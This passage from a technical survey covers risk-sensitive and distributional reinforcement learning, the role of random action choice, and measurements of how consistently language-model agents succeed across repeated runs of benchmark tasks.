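One reason may be that quantile updates are steadier. Ordinary learning moves the estimated mean in proportion to the error, so a single reward of 1,000 can shift it a long way. A quantile moves by at most one fixed step, however extreme the reward. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) estimates the mean by averaging the learned quantiles, and splits the error in that estimate into a part due to limited data and a part that remains at convergence. An agent can benefit from a reduction in the first part even if the second never disappears. Rowland and colleagues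 also mention the hypothesis that predicting a whole distribution gives the network more to learn from.

The size of the benefit varies. On a task with a simulated running dog, *FLAG* (2026) replaced its distributional network with one that predicted only the mean, and the score fell from 0.680 to 0.576, though the 95% intervals overlapped slightly.

Other measurements show that an agent's score is a poor guide to whether its predicted spread of returns is accurate. Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, froze trained policies on four simulated robots and compared the predicted returns with sampled ones. IQN's predicted standard deviation was between 1.2 and 11 times the real one. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 11 times the real one, and another distributional method's was 22 times. The two methods scored 2,019 and 2,180, against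 2,187 for an agent that learned only the mean. These results support Prasad's finding of false spread, using quite different tasks, but they don't test whether the spread would change a choice between actions.

Groom and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a robot manipulation task. For a fixed policy, a method called Value Flows learned a return distribution about three times as far from the true one as IQN's. Yet agents using the two methods succeeded 57% and 59% of the time across the group of tasks that includes this one.

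Steadier returns don't prove that an agent has estimated its risk correctly. The method in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises actions whose estimated values fluctuate during training or differ between copies of the learner. This penalty measures uncertainty about the mean return more than the spread of returns, and the convergence proof requires it to be bounded but not accurate. One version still cut the standard deviation of returns by 63% in a case study of superconductor manufacturing.

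### Attempts at repair

Prasad tried three fixes for QR-DQN. Averaging five networks lowered the share of refuted top trade-offs from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. It also produced the only confirmed trade-offs in MinAtar, all eight of them in Breakout. Training agents to maximise CVaR at level 0.25 left 88–98% refuted and none confirmed, so an agent can optimise the tail of its predictions without making that tail more accurate.

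The third repair rescaled the predicted gaps to match real ones on part of the data. This worked in RiskyGrid because the predictions were already in the right order. In MinAtar, the rescaling that lowered refutations also shrank the top gaps to 12–22% of their original size, and no real trade-offs were detected. Rescaled predictions can therefore pass a calibration check because they never indicate any risk.

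Learned distributions can also be too narrow. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows IQN's predictions losing spread in a chain of four states where the only randomness comes at the end. One version of the paper's correction shifts the learning target for the quantile at level τ by ε(2τ − 1). With ε = 0.5, the 10th percentile moves down by 0.4, the 90th moves up by 0.4, and the mean stays the same. The paper reports better results in risk-sensitive navigation and Atari games. But the correction is the same in every state, so it would also widen the predictions for a Breakout game in which the ball is already lost.

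Groom and colleagues' own method, FlowIQN, can lose spread for a different reason. When the environment is random and each recorded transition shows only one outcome, FlowIQN averages the quantiles over the possible outcomes. For the narrow route on the training floor, this would give 7.04 at every quantile level, and the CVaR would no longer reflect the risk of a fall. They suggest sampling several next states for each action, which is easier in a simulator than in a real building.

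Haußmann and Kandemir focus on rare events. A set of 128 equally weighted returns can't represent a probability between zero and 1/128 (about 0.8%). Their method learns a smooth density from which the agent can draw any number of returns. For a disaster with probability 0.5%, its estimate was off by about 17%, while methods with 128 fixed returns were off by a factor of more than 100. The density works poorly when returns take only a few exact values, like the robot's −50 and 10, so the method uses a fixed set in those cases.

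Conformal prediction leaves the learned distribution unchanged and adds a margin of error based on data held back from training. Gan, Lu and colleagues apply it to runs too long to observe in full in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025). They add up the first few observed rewards, draw the rest of the return from the learned distribution, and measure how far the total lies from the predicted mean. In synthetic tests and a standard driving task, their intervals contained the real return more reliably than intervals from uncorrected quantiles did.

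However, an interval can have the required coverage and still leave out every disaster. Suppose the robot makes 99 crossings of the training floor and the designer wants a 90% interval around the predicted mean of 7.04. The basic method uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. About five crossings end in a fall, with an error of 57.04, and the others have an error of 2.96. The margin is then 2.96, and the interval runs from about 4.1 to 10, which covers 95% of crossings but none of the falls.

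The guarantee also requires the calibration data and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (*UNIQ*, 2026). Crossings of a dry floor and a wet floor are not exchangeable, and the same interval covers only 77.6% of crossings on the wet floor.

### Testing the tail in a changed environment

Prasad's main audit restarted each game under the rules used in training, so it doesn't show what happens when those rules change. Prasad partly addressed this by testing two ready-made QR-DQN agents with a 25% chance that the game would repeat the previous action. The agents had learned full-size Atari games in which every action worked as intended. The audit confirmed none of the top trade-offs in either game and refuted all 14 in Breakout. But the average real gap in those 14 states was zero even after the change, so there was no new trade-off to predict.

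A better experiment would need a game with trade-offs whose consequences arrive many steps later. After training, the experimenter would freeze each policy and record three numbers for every action in the test states: the learned mean, the learned CVaR, and the real CVaR estimated from thousands of restarts. She would then change the game, restart it from the same states, and see which number best predicted the new mean returns.

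Suppose the real CVaR from training predicts results under a given train-test change better than the learned mean does, but the learned CVaR doesn't. Then the problem is the network's estimate, and a better way of learning distributions could help. If the real CVaR doesn't predict them better either, no improvement in learning will make the training tail a reliable guide to results under that change.

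The answer will probably depend on which change is made, so the experiment should include several. In the two-route example, a preference for the wide route helps if the floor becomes slippery but hurts if an obstacle blocks that route.

Each condition would also need many training runs, because the false trade-offs differ between runs. The runs are unlikely to cost too much, since Prasad's whole audit used less than $9 of computing time.

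## Whether random action choice adds risk or removes it

A designer can remove risk by stopping a trained robot from choosing its actions at random, if the randomness is only left over from exploration. In some problems, though, the best policy has to choose at random, and removing the randomness makes the policy worse.

### Falling because of exploration

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018) contains the standard example of random action choice adding risk. An agent must get from one end of a cliff to the other on a 4-by-12 grid. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a step over the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. To explore, the agent chooses a random move 10% of the time. The shortest path takes 13 moves and runs along the edge, while a path along the far side of the grid takes 17.

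Two standard algorithms learn different paths because they adjust their values towards different targets:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

SARSA target = reward + γ × value of the next action the agent actually takes

Q-learning estimates what each square would be worth if the agent stopped exploring, so it learns the path along the cliff edge. On each of 11 squares of that path, exploration gives the agent a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff, so about a quarter of its attempts end in a fall. SARSA's estimates account for those falls, so it learns to walk further from the edge. During learning, SARSA earned a reward of roughly −25 per run and Q-learning roughly −50, even though Q-learning had found the better path for an agent that never explores. If exploration gradually stops, both algorithms learn the path along the edge.

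The two-route robot shows the same difference. Suppose it takes a wrong step in 10% of its crossings. Q-learning would value the narrow route at 8.8, because it counts only slips, and would choose that route even though its mean return with the wrong steps is 2.92. SARSA would learn the 2.92, which is correct while the wrong steps continue, and take the wide route. But if the designer switches off the wrong steps for deployment, Q-learning's value of 8.8 is correct, and the SARSA robot loses an average of 3.8 per crossing by avoiding the narrow route.

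The "Whisky and Gold" environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) lets the agent change its own exploration rate. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the gold gives 50. A flask of whisky on the way gives 5, but drinking it raises the exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the run. Ignoring walls, an agent that moves at random 90% of the time advances an average of only a tenth of a square per move, so each remaining square takes about nine extra moves. Drinking the whisky therefore loses more reward than it gains, even one square from the gold. Q-learning's target is computed as if the best action always comes next, so it includes the 5 points for the whisky but not the penalty for the extra random moves. Setting exploration to zero before deployment wouldn't help if drinking the whisky raised it again.

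### Deploying the most likely action

The usual remedy is to train with random actions, then always take the policy's most probable action in deployment. Turning down a language model's sampling temperature is similar. On the training floor, always taking the most probable action lowers the robot's fall probability from 4.94% to 2% and raises its mean return from 7.04 to 8.8.

*Beyond Expected Return* follows this practice and removes the random sampling from policies trained with SAC when evaluating them. The returns could still vary widely when noise disturbed the actions, as an imperfect motor can. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the typical distance of a return from the median was 1.7 when only the starting position varied and 119 when action noise was added. For TD3, whose policies are already deterministic, the figures were 0.7 and 108.

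The remedy also creates its own mismatch, because the values and return distributions learned in training may describe the noisy policy rather than the one the designer deploys. Qian and colleagues' grid-world experiment had a similar mismatch.

Worse, some of the random choices may have been useful. In the branching tree of Ghosh and colleagues, a coin toss at the top lets a memoryless agent eventually reach the goal, whether the goal is at the far left or the far right. If a designer replaces the coin toss with a fixed choice, the agent repeats the same path forever and never reaches the goal in half of the environments.

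### Why a known environment needs no coin

When the agent knows its environment and sees its full state, randomness can't raise the best mean return. If the policy picks action a with probability π(a|s), its value in state s is an average, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it:

Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) ≤ max over a of Q(s, a)

The same inequality holds in every state, so some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one.

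For a single choice between two routes, CVaR gives the same answer. If z is the target return that gives the CVaR of the random choice, the mean shortfall below z is the weighted average of the two routes' shortfalls. At least one route therefore has a mean shortfall no larger than that average, and its CVaR is at least as good as that of the random choice. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) proves that deterministic rules are also enough when the agent applies CVaR again at every step, though for other risk measures a random policy may be strictly better.

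### Guessing without a memory

The argument for deterministic policies fails when the same state can occur in several environments and the agent can't remember what it has tried. The simplest case is Ghosh and colleagues' clothing task, where the agent guesses a picture's label until it guesses correctly.

Write p_y for the agent's belief that label y is correct, and π_y for the probability that it guesses y. If y is correct, the agent makes 1/π_y − 1 wrong guesses on average before it succeeds. Averaging over the labels gives

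wrong guesses = Σ p_y/π_y − 1.

Moving a little probability from label x to label y lowers this number whenever p_y/π_y² is larger than p_x/π_x². At the best policy no such move helps, so p/π² must be the same for every label. The agent should therefore guess each label in proportion to the square root of its probability.

If the agent believes the two labels have probabilities 0.64 and 0.36, the square roots of these are 0.8 and 0.6, so it guesses the labels in a 4 to 3 ratio. The table compares this with other ways of guessing.

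| Way of guessing | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always the likelier label | Infinite (36% of runs never end) |
| Each label half the time | 1.00 |
| In proportion to the beliefs | 1.00 |
| In proportion to their square roots | 0.96 |
| The likelier label first, then either at random | 0.72 |
| The likelier label first, then the other | 0.36 |

Getting the proportions exactly right saves only 0.04 guesses. Varying the guesses at all matters far more, and having some memory matters more still. The method with 0.72 wrong guesses only requires the agent to know whether it has already guessed. In Ghosh and colleagues' test with ten labels, even an agent that guessed at random after its first mistake did better on new pictures than the DQN agent.

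The square-root rule also assumes that the agent can keep trying. If only the first guess counts, the agent should always pick the more likely label, which is wrong 36% of the time, compared with 48% for the 4-to-3 mixture. A limit on the number of tries can also make it better to repeat the most likely label. Suppose the agent gives one label a probability of 91% and nine others 1% each, and the run stops after 20 guesses, the limit in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the top label leads to 1.8 wrong guesses on average, slightly fewer than the 1.9 under the square-root rule.

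### When only the worst score counts

Choosing actions at random can also help an agent that observes the full state, if the designer judges the policy by the worst of several scores. An example in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) has two actions. The first costs 5 with probability 0.1, the second costs 1.4 with probability 0.5, and each otherwise costs nothing. The risk of each action is the larger of two scores, and lower is better.

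| Choice | 0.8 × mean + 0.2 × CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.5 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Second action | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Fair coin between them | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

In this example the coin simply averages each column. It lowers the risk because the two actions do badly on different scores.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, work out when a random decision can be better than every fixed one. If the probabilities are known, a fixed decision is enough whenever the risk measure never rates a mixture as less risky than all of its components. CVaR has this property, but some measures that penalise deviations from the mean do not. If the probabilities are uncertain and the decision maker dislikes that uncertainty, Delage and colleagues can construct a problem in which a random decision beats every fixed one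 for any risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition.

Planning for the worst environment in an uncertainty set is a case of this kind, with one score per environment. Suppose the robot's building has exactly one of two faults. If the ledge is slippery, the narrow route returns −3.44 and the wide route returns 5. If the wide corridor is blocked, the narrow route returns 7.04 and the wide route returns −10. A robot that always takes the narrow route can guarantee only −3.44, and one that always takes the wide route can guarantee only −10. If the robot takes the wide route with probability 0.41, its mean return is about 0.03 whichever fault the building has.

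In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent tries one of two locks at each step, with γ = 0.5. Opening the first is worth 1 and opening the second is worth 2. The first opens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p can be any value from 0 to 1. If the agent always tries the same lock, it is guaranteed nothing, because in the worst case that lock never opens. The best policy tries the first lock with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%, and guarantees 0.85. It favours the less valuable lock because, if it tried both equally often, the worst case would be that only that one opens.

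Memory can replace much of this randomness, but not always all of it. In Grand-Clément's problem with two doors, one of which always gives a reward, an agent must choose its first door at random to guarantee 4.29. An agent that starts with a fixed door and switches if it gets no reward still guarantees 3.84.

### Before or after the draw

These guarantees depend on the order of events. The designer fixes the probabilities, nature picks the environment, and then the agent draws its action. Nature may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If nature could see the draw before picking, it would block the corridor whenever the robot chose the wide route and wet the ledge whenever the robot chose the narrow one. The robot's best option would then be to always take the narrow route, which would give −3.44.

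Howard Raiffa made the same point about the Ellsberg paradox in 1961. A person betting on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls can toss a fair coin to pick the colour. The chance of winning is then one half, whatever the mixture. This fails if somebody can change the urn after seeing how the coin landed. In a model by Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) that reverses the usual order, experimenters can pay people for one randomly chosen answer without giving them a reason to misreport their beliefs.

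The order of moves explains why some robust problems never need random policies. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, nature can choose a separate worst case for each action, so it loses nothing by not seeing the draw. Grand-Clément proves that a deterministic policy is then optimal, and Zhang and colleagues prove the same for their version, which uses a penalty instead of a fixed set. A designer who uses such a set will therefore see no benefit from randomness, even if the real building can have only one fault.

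The robot's random choice of route doesn't affect whether a floor is wet, but a thief who watches which route it takes can react. Even when nothing in the building reacts, the guarantee of 0.03 is an average over the robot's random choices. If the fault is a blocked corridor, a robot that crosses once still has a 41% chance of choosing that corridor.

### Rewarding an agent for being unpredictable

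Many algorithms, including SAC, reward randomness directly. At each step, they add a bonus to the objective:

reward + w × entropy of the action choice

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It is 0 for a fixed action and log n for n equally likely actions. The weight w sets how much the entropy bonus counts. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this bonus protects against certain changes in the rewards and the environment.

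The result for rewards is easy to check for a single choice among n actions. Suppose an adversary can lower the reward of each action a by d_a, or raise it if d_a is negative, as long as the average of exp(d_a) over the actions is at most 1. The adversary does the most damage with d_a = log(n × π_a), which cuts most from the actions that the policy takes most often. The worst-case mean reward is then

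mean reward + entropy − log n.

The last term is the same for every policy, so an agent that maximises reward plus entropy with w = 1 also maximises its worst-case reward. If two actions are equally good, an agent that takes each half the time loses nothing, while one that almost always takes the same action can lose up to log 2, or about 0.69.

The guarantee for changed transitions has more conditions. Rewards must be positive, and the agent must train on a pessimistic reward instead of the real one. In a run of T steps, the pessimistic reward is 1/T times the logarithm of the real reward, plus the entropy of the next state. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the method is not robust with respect to this pessimistic reward. The adversary has a budget for the whole run, which it can use for large changes in a few states or small changes in many. The guaranteed budget grows with the policy's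 entropy, so a more random policy can withstand larger changes.

The theorem measures a change by how much probability it takes away from the transitions seen in training, so it can cover events that CVaR misses. If a ledge never made the robot slip in training but does so 20% of the time in operation, the probability of a safe step falls by a factor of 1.25, which uses only a limited part of the budget. A solid wall makes some transitions impossible, so the measured change is infinite.

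Eysenbach and Levine's opening experiment therefore goes further than the theorem. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal on an open surface, then added an obstacle. The policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy trained with the entropy bonus used many routes and often got around it. This protection would probably disappear if the deployed policy always took its most likely action. The wide spread of SAC's returns in *Beyond Expected Return* is also weak evidence for or against the theorem, because that evaluation switched off the policy's randomness.

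The two-route example suggests that the bonus has to be large to make much difference, and Eysenbach and Levine also find robustness only when its weight is relatively large. Suppose the bonus applies only to the choice of route. With w = 1, the robot takes the narrow route 88% of the time. Its mean return rises from −3.44 to −2.5 on the slippery floor and falls by 0.24 on the training floor. With w = 10, it takes the narrow route 55% of the time. Its mean return is then 0.35 on the slippery floor, and its return on the training floor is 0.92 lower than without the bonus. Always taking the wide route would give a return of 5 on both floors.

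### Randomness in the wrong places

An entropy bonus can also be the right response to uncertainty, but only under a particular belief about which action is correct. Ghosh and colleagues, building on earlier work by Eysenbach and Levine, describe a case in which the bonus makes an agent choose action k with probability proportional to exp(r_k), where r_k is the reward for that action. By the square-root rule, this is the best memoryless way to guess if the probability that k is correct is proportional to exp(2r_k). The agent acts as if it held that belief, regardless of whether the training data support it.

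When the implied belief is wrong, the policy is random in the wrong states. In the branching tree, the agent should flip a coin only at the top. A general bonus encourages random choices at every level, and the resulting errors compound. If the agent takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each level below the top, fewer than 0.3% of its attempts succeed in a tree with fifty levels. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the tree gets deeper, any policy that stays random everywhere loses almost all of its advantage over one that moves completely at random.

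The robot faces the same problem on the ledge. Choosing a route at random at the entrance doesn't affect its balance. But if the ledge takes ten steps and the robot has a 3% chance of misstepping on each one, it falls in 26% of crossings, even on a dry floor.

Ghosh and colleagues' remedy is to make the randomness depend on what the agent doesn't know. In a maze like those it trained on, the agent should follow a fixed path, and in an unfamiliar one it should explore at random. Their LEEP algorithm approximates this. In three games, it beat a PPO agent that already had an entropy bonus.

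### Deciding where to randomise

If the designer knows the environment and the robot can see its full state, she can switch the randomness off after training, unless random action choice does better under her risk measure. If she doesn't know the environment but has a belief about it, giving the robot memory usually helps more than making it act randomly. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the best policy with memory is still deterministic, because it can plan in advance what to try after each result. An agent that can't remember those results can use randomness as a substitute.

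In worst-case planning, however, even an agent with memory may gain from choosing its first action at random. This helps if the environment is already fixed when the agent draws its action, or if an opponent can't see the draw, but not if the opponent can respond to each action.

The designer also has to check how much harm one bad random choice can do. A wrong label loses a single point and the agent can try again, so varying the guesses does little harm. On the ledge, a random step can end the run, too late for the robot to use anything it learns from the mistake. If she wants an unpredictable robot there, she should let it make one random choice at the entrance and then walk as steadily as it can.

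A random policy can be hard to defend even when it is useful. Grand-Clément gives the example of healthcare, where part of a treatment decision would depend on a random number generator. A hospital might reasonably accept a weaker guarantee to avoid telling two patients with the same condition that chance decided their treatments.

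## What repeated runs of language-model agents show

A language model is a stochastic policy too. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the model's state as the prompt plus the text written so far. The model's action is to add the next token (a word or part of a word), which it samples from a probability distribution. An agent built on such a model also uses websites and software tools, so two runs of the same task can differ because the tools respond differently or because the model samples different text. The agent may also do worse on tasks unlike those it trained on. In 2026, several research groups measured these effects by giving agents the same tasks repeatedly.

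### Average success and pass^k

Most of these tests count a completed task as a return of 1 and a failed one as 0, so the mean return is the average success rate. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this chance is p^k. With p = 0.9, an agent would succeed in all of eight runs only 43% of the time.

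To estimate pass^k, researchers usually run each task n times, count the successes c, and work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. *Bank-World* (2026) notes that this figure predicts the results of new runs only if the runs are independent and the set-up stays the same. In its test of 25 banking tasks with eight runs each, a Gemini agent completed 19 tasks at least once but none in all eight runs, while a Claude Opus agent completed 17 at least once and six in all eight.

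Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose both succeed in half of their runs. The first has a 50% chance of success on every task, so its pass^3 is 12.5%. The second always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest, so its pass^3 is 50%.

### Three runs of 361 computer tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single runs and completed 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs. If every task had the same 70.2% chance of success and the runs were independent, it would have completed only 34.6% (0.702³) of the tasks in all three. Much of the variation in outcomes therefore comes from differences between tasks that the agent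 can do and tasks that it can't.

Tasks completed in every run contribute 61.2 points to the average success rate, so the other 9 points must come from tasks with one or two successes. These make up between 13.5% of all tasks, if each had two successes, and 27%, if each had one. By the law of total variance, chance differences between runs of the same task then account for roughly 22–43% of the variance in success.

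The table shows how the results changed when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered the desktop or the instructions. Each cell gives the average success rate followed by pass^3, both in percent.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 / 45.4 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 50.8 / 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes | 56.1 / 41.6 | 67.5 / 55.7 | 51.6 / 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1 / 57.6 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 55.5 / 38.2 |
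| Retries with feedback | 73.0 / 63.2 | 77.4 / 70.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |

The cosmetic changes affected the wallpaper, icons, cursor size, time zone and position of the dock. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. That drop was larger than the table shows, because the second row combines one of the original runs with two runs on altered desktops. If Claude's original run in that row scored about 70%, the two new runs averaged about 66%.

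Unclear instructions mattered more for GPT-5. One task was to make Times New Roman the default font, which could mean the default for the open document or for all new documents. The agent changed the open document, but the benchmark required the global setting. The user's intention is hidden from the agent here, much as the environment is in an epistemic POMDP. An agent that interprets the instruction differently from run to run will succeed only some of the time.

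Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the benchmark's scoring code to write the clearer instructions, so the gains from them are probably larger than a real user could achieve. The feedback also drew on that code, and agents could retry up to five times. But Kimi's average rose only to 62.3% when it was told to try again without feedback, so the information in the feedback helped beyond the extra attempts.

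Agents also chose different plans in different runs. When GPT-5 received a plan based on its earlier successes and failures, and then a revised one, its pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest this was because Claude often worked through code, whose effects didn't appear in the screenshots used to write the plans.

### What switching off sampling does

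A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the policy is deterministic in principle, but identical prompts can still produce different text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes, including rounding errors that depend on the order of calculations and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

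Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed much of this variation by using software whose results don't depend on the other requests. The effect on three smaller agents was mixed.

| Agent | With sampling: average / pass^3 | Without sampling: average / pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 / 22.2 | 29.3 / 16.6 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 / 12.5 | 25.9 / 18.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3 / 15.2 | 29.0 / 20.5 |

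All three agents still completed some tasks in one run and failed them in another. Since the models now gave nearly identical responses to identical screens, most of the remaining variation probably came from the computer and the websites. A page that loads a second late, for example, produces a different screenshot and can lead to a different action.

Switching off sampling can also raise pass^k without raising the agent's average success rate. Suppose an agent interprets each of many unclear instructions correctly half the time. At temperature zero, it might always get half the instructions right and always get the others wrong. Its average would stay at 50% while pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 50%. Users whose tasks were among the failures would be worse off, because trying again would no longer help.

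### Tool faults and reworded instructions

Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures covering four areas: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with altered conditions, reports confidence that matches its results, and avoids breaking rules or causing harm. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research and web tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

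To test agents under altered conditions, they made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of the tools' data, and reworded each instruction in five ways. The score is the success rate under the change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 60% to 54% scores 0.9.

Most agents scored close to 1 when tools were faulty or data formats changed, but many did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. This may be because a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas nothing alerts the agent that an instruction has been reworded. The faults may also have been too easy to handle, and Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

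Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and traced about 80% of failures to problems with tools. But this category includes searches that found nothing and steps the agent attempted too early, and repeating the call won't fix those. Li and colleagues also gave this category priority whenever several applied to a run.

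### Whether consistency has kept pace

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though average success rose considerably. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Part of this slow progress may come from how they measure consistency. For a task with success rate p, their score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 both for an agent that always succeeds and for one that always fails. If an agent improves from no successes in five runs to three, its score drops from 1 to 0.04. Pass^k can't fall when an agent succeeds more often, so it is a better measure for a user who needs the work done.

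Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. They reset all the databases before every run, so the variation came from the agent and from a simulated customer whose replies could differ between runs. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in every run, in only some runs or in none.

| Model | Average success | Every run | Some runs | No run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
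| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 13.8% | 42.4% | 43.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success, but the number of tasks completed in all runs was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is also much more consistent than the older GPT-5.4, despite a lower average. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, average success doubled and the share of tasks completed in all runs more than tripled.

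*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar change in agents that diagnose the causes of software failures. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once in three runs by only 2–7 percentage points. The share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. With Luna, one agent's score ranged from 62% to 76% between runs, so a comparison based on single runs could easily rank two methods incorrectly.

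Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues reported less uniform progress in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026). They ran each model five times on 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19 tasks in its first run, and completed 8 of those in every other run too. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol completed 37 in its first run and 26 of those in every other run. Claude Opus 5.5 also repeated a larger share of its first-run successes than Opus 5 did (34 of 47, against 22 of 34). But Opus 5.5 was less consistent than Opus 5 on 50 professional tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Its result varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 38% of tasks, compared with 22% for Opus 5.

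Sediqin and colleagues analyzed the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so about 22% of the total came from differences between runs. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

The most recent results come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four similar versions. The models had no tools, so differences between runs of a question came from the model and the computers running it, not from a changing environment.

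| Model | Average success | Expected for all 16 runs if equal and independent | Actual success in all 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |

Each group's 16 runs consist of four runs of each of its four versions. As in the computer tasks, failures cluster on particular questions, but they don't cluster much by group. For Gemini 4 Carbon, assuming the four versions are independent predicts 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. A model that fails one version usually succeeds on the others, so most of these failures don't come from a missing skill.

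Longer reasoning helped mainly with text questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of questions it answered correctly in all 16 runs rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

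### Training on the tail of reward

Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B on business tasks. Its average success rate on their benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. They report only the average for the trained model, so the gain might come from more consistent work on familiar tasks or from occasional success on new ones.

The training objective affects which of these is more likely. If a run can only succeed or fail, the return distribution for one task depends only on the success rate, p. Raising p therefore never lowers CVaR, pass^k or the mean, but the size of the gain differs between them. The table gives the gain in each objective per unit increase in p for a hard task, a medium task and one that the agent has nearly mastered.

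| Objective for one task | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass^3, p³ | 0.03 | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Exponential objective, β = 2 | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Exponential objective, β = −2 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1.95 |

CVaR at level 0.2 is zero until the agent succeeds in more than 80% of runs, because before that the worst fifth contains only failures. An agent trained on CVaR from the start would learn nothing from harder tasks. EPOpt avoids a similar problem by training on all the runs at first.

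The exponential objective is (1/β) log E[exp(βr)], where r is the reward. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to help models explore, and *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) notes that a positive β makes it risk-seeking. It then favours rare successes on hard tasks, so "risk-sensitive" training can encourage risk-taking. A negative β gives more weight to tasks the agent already completes most of the time.

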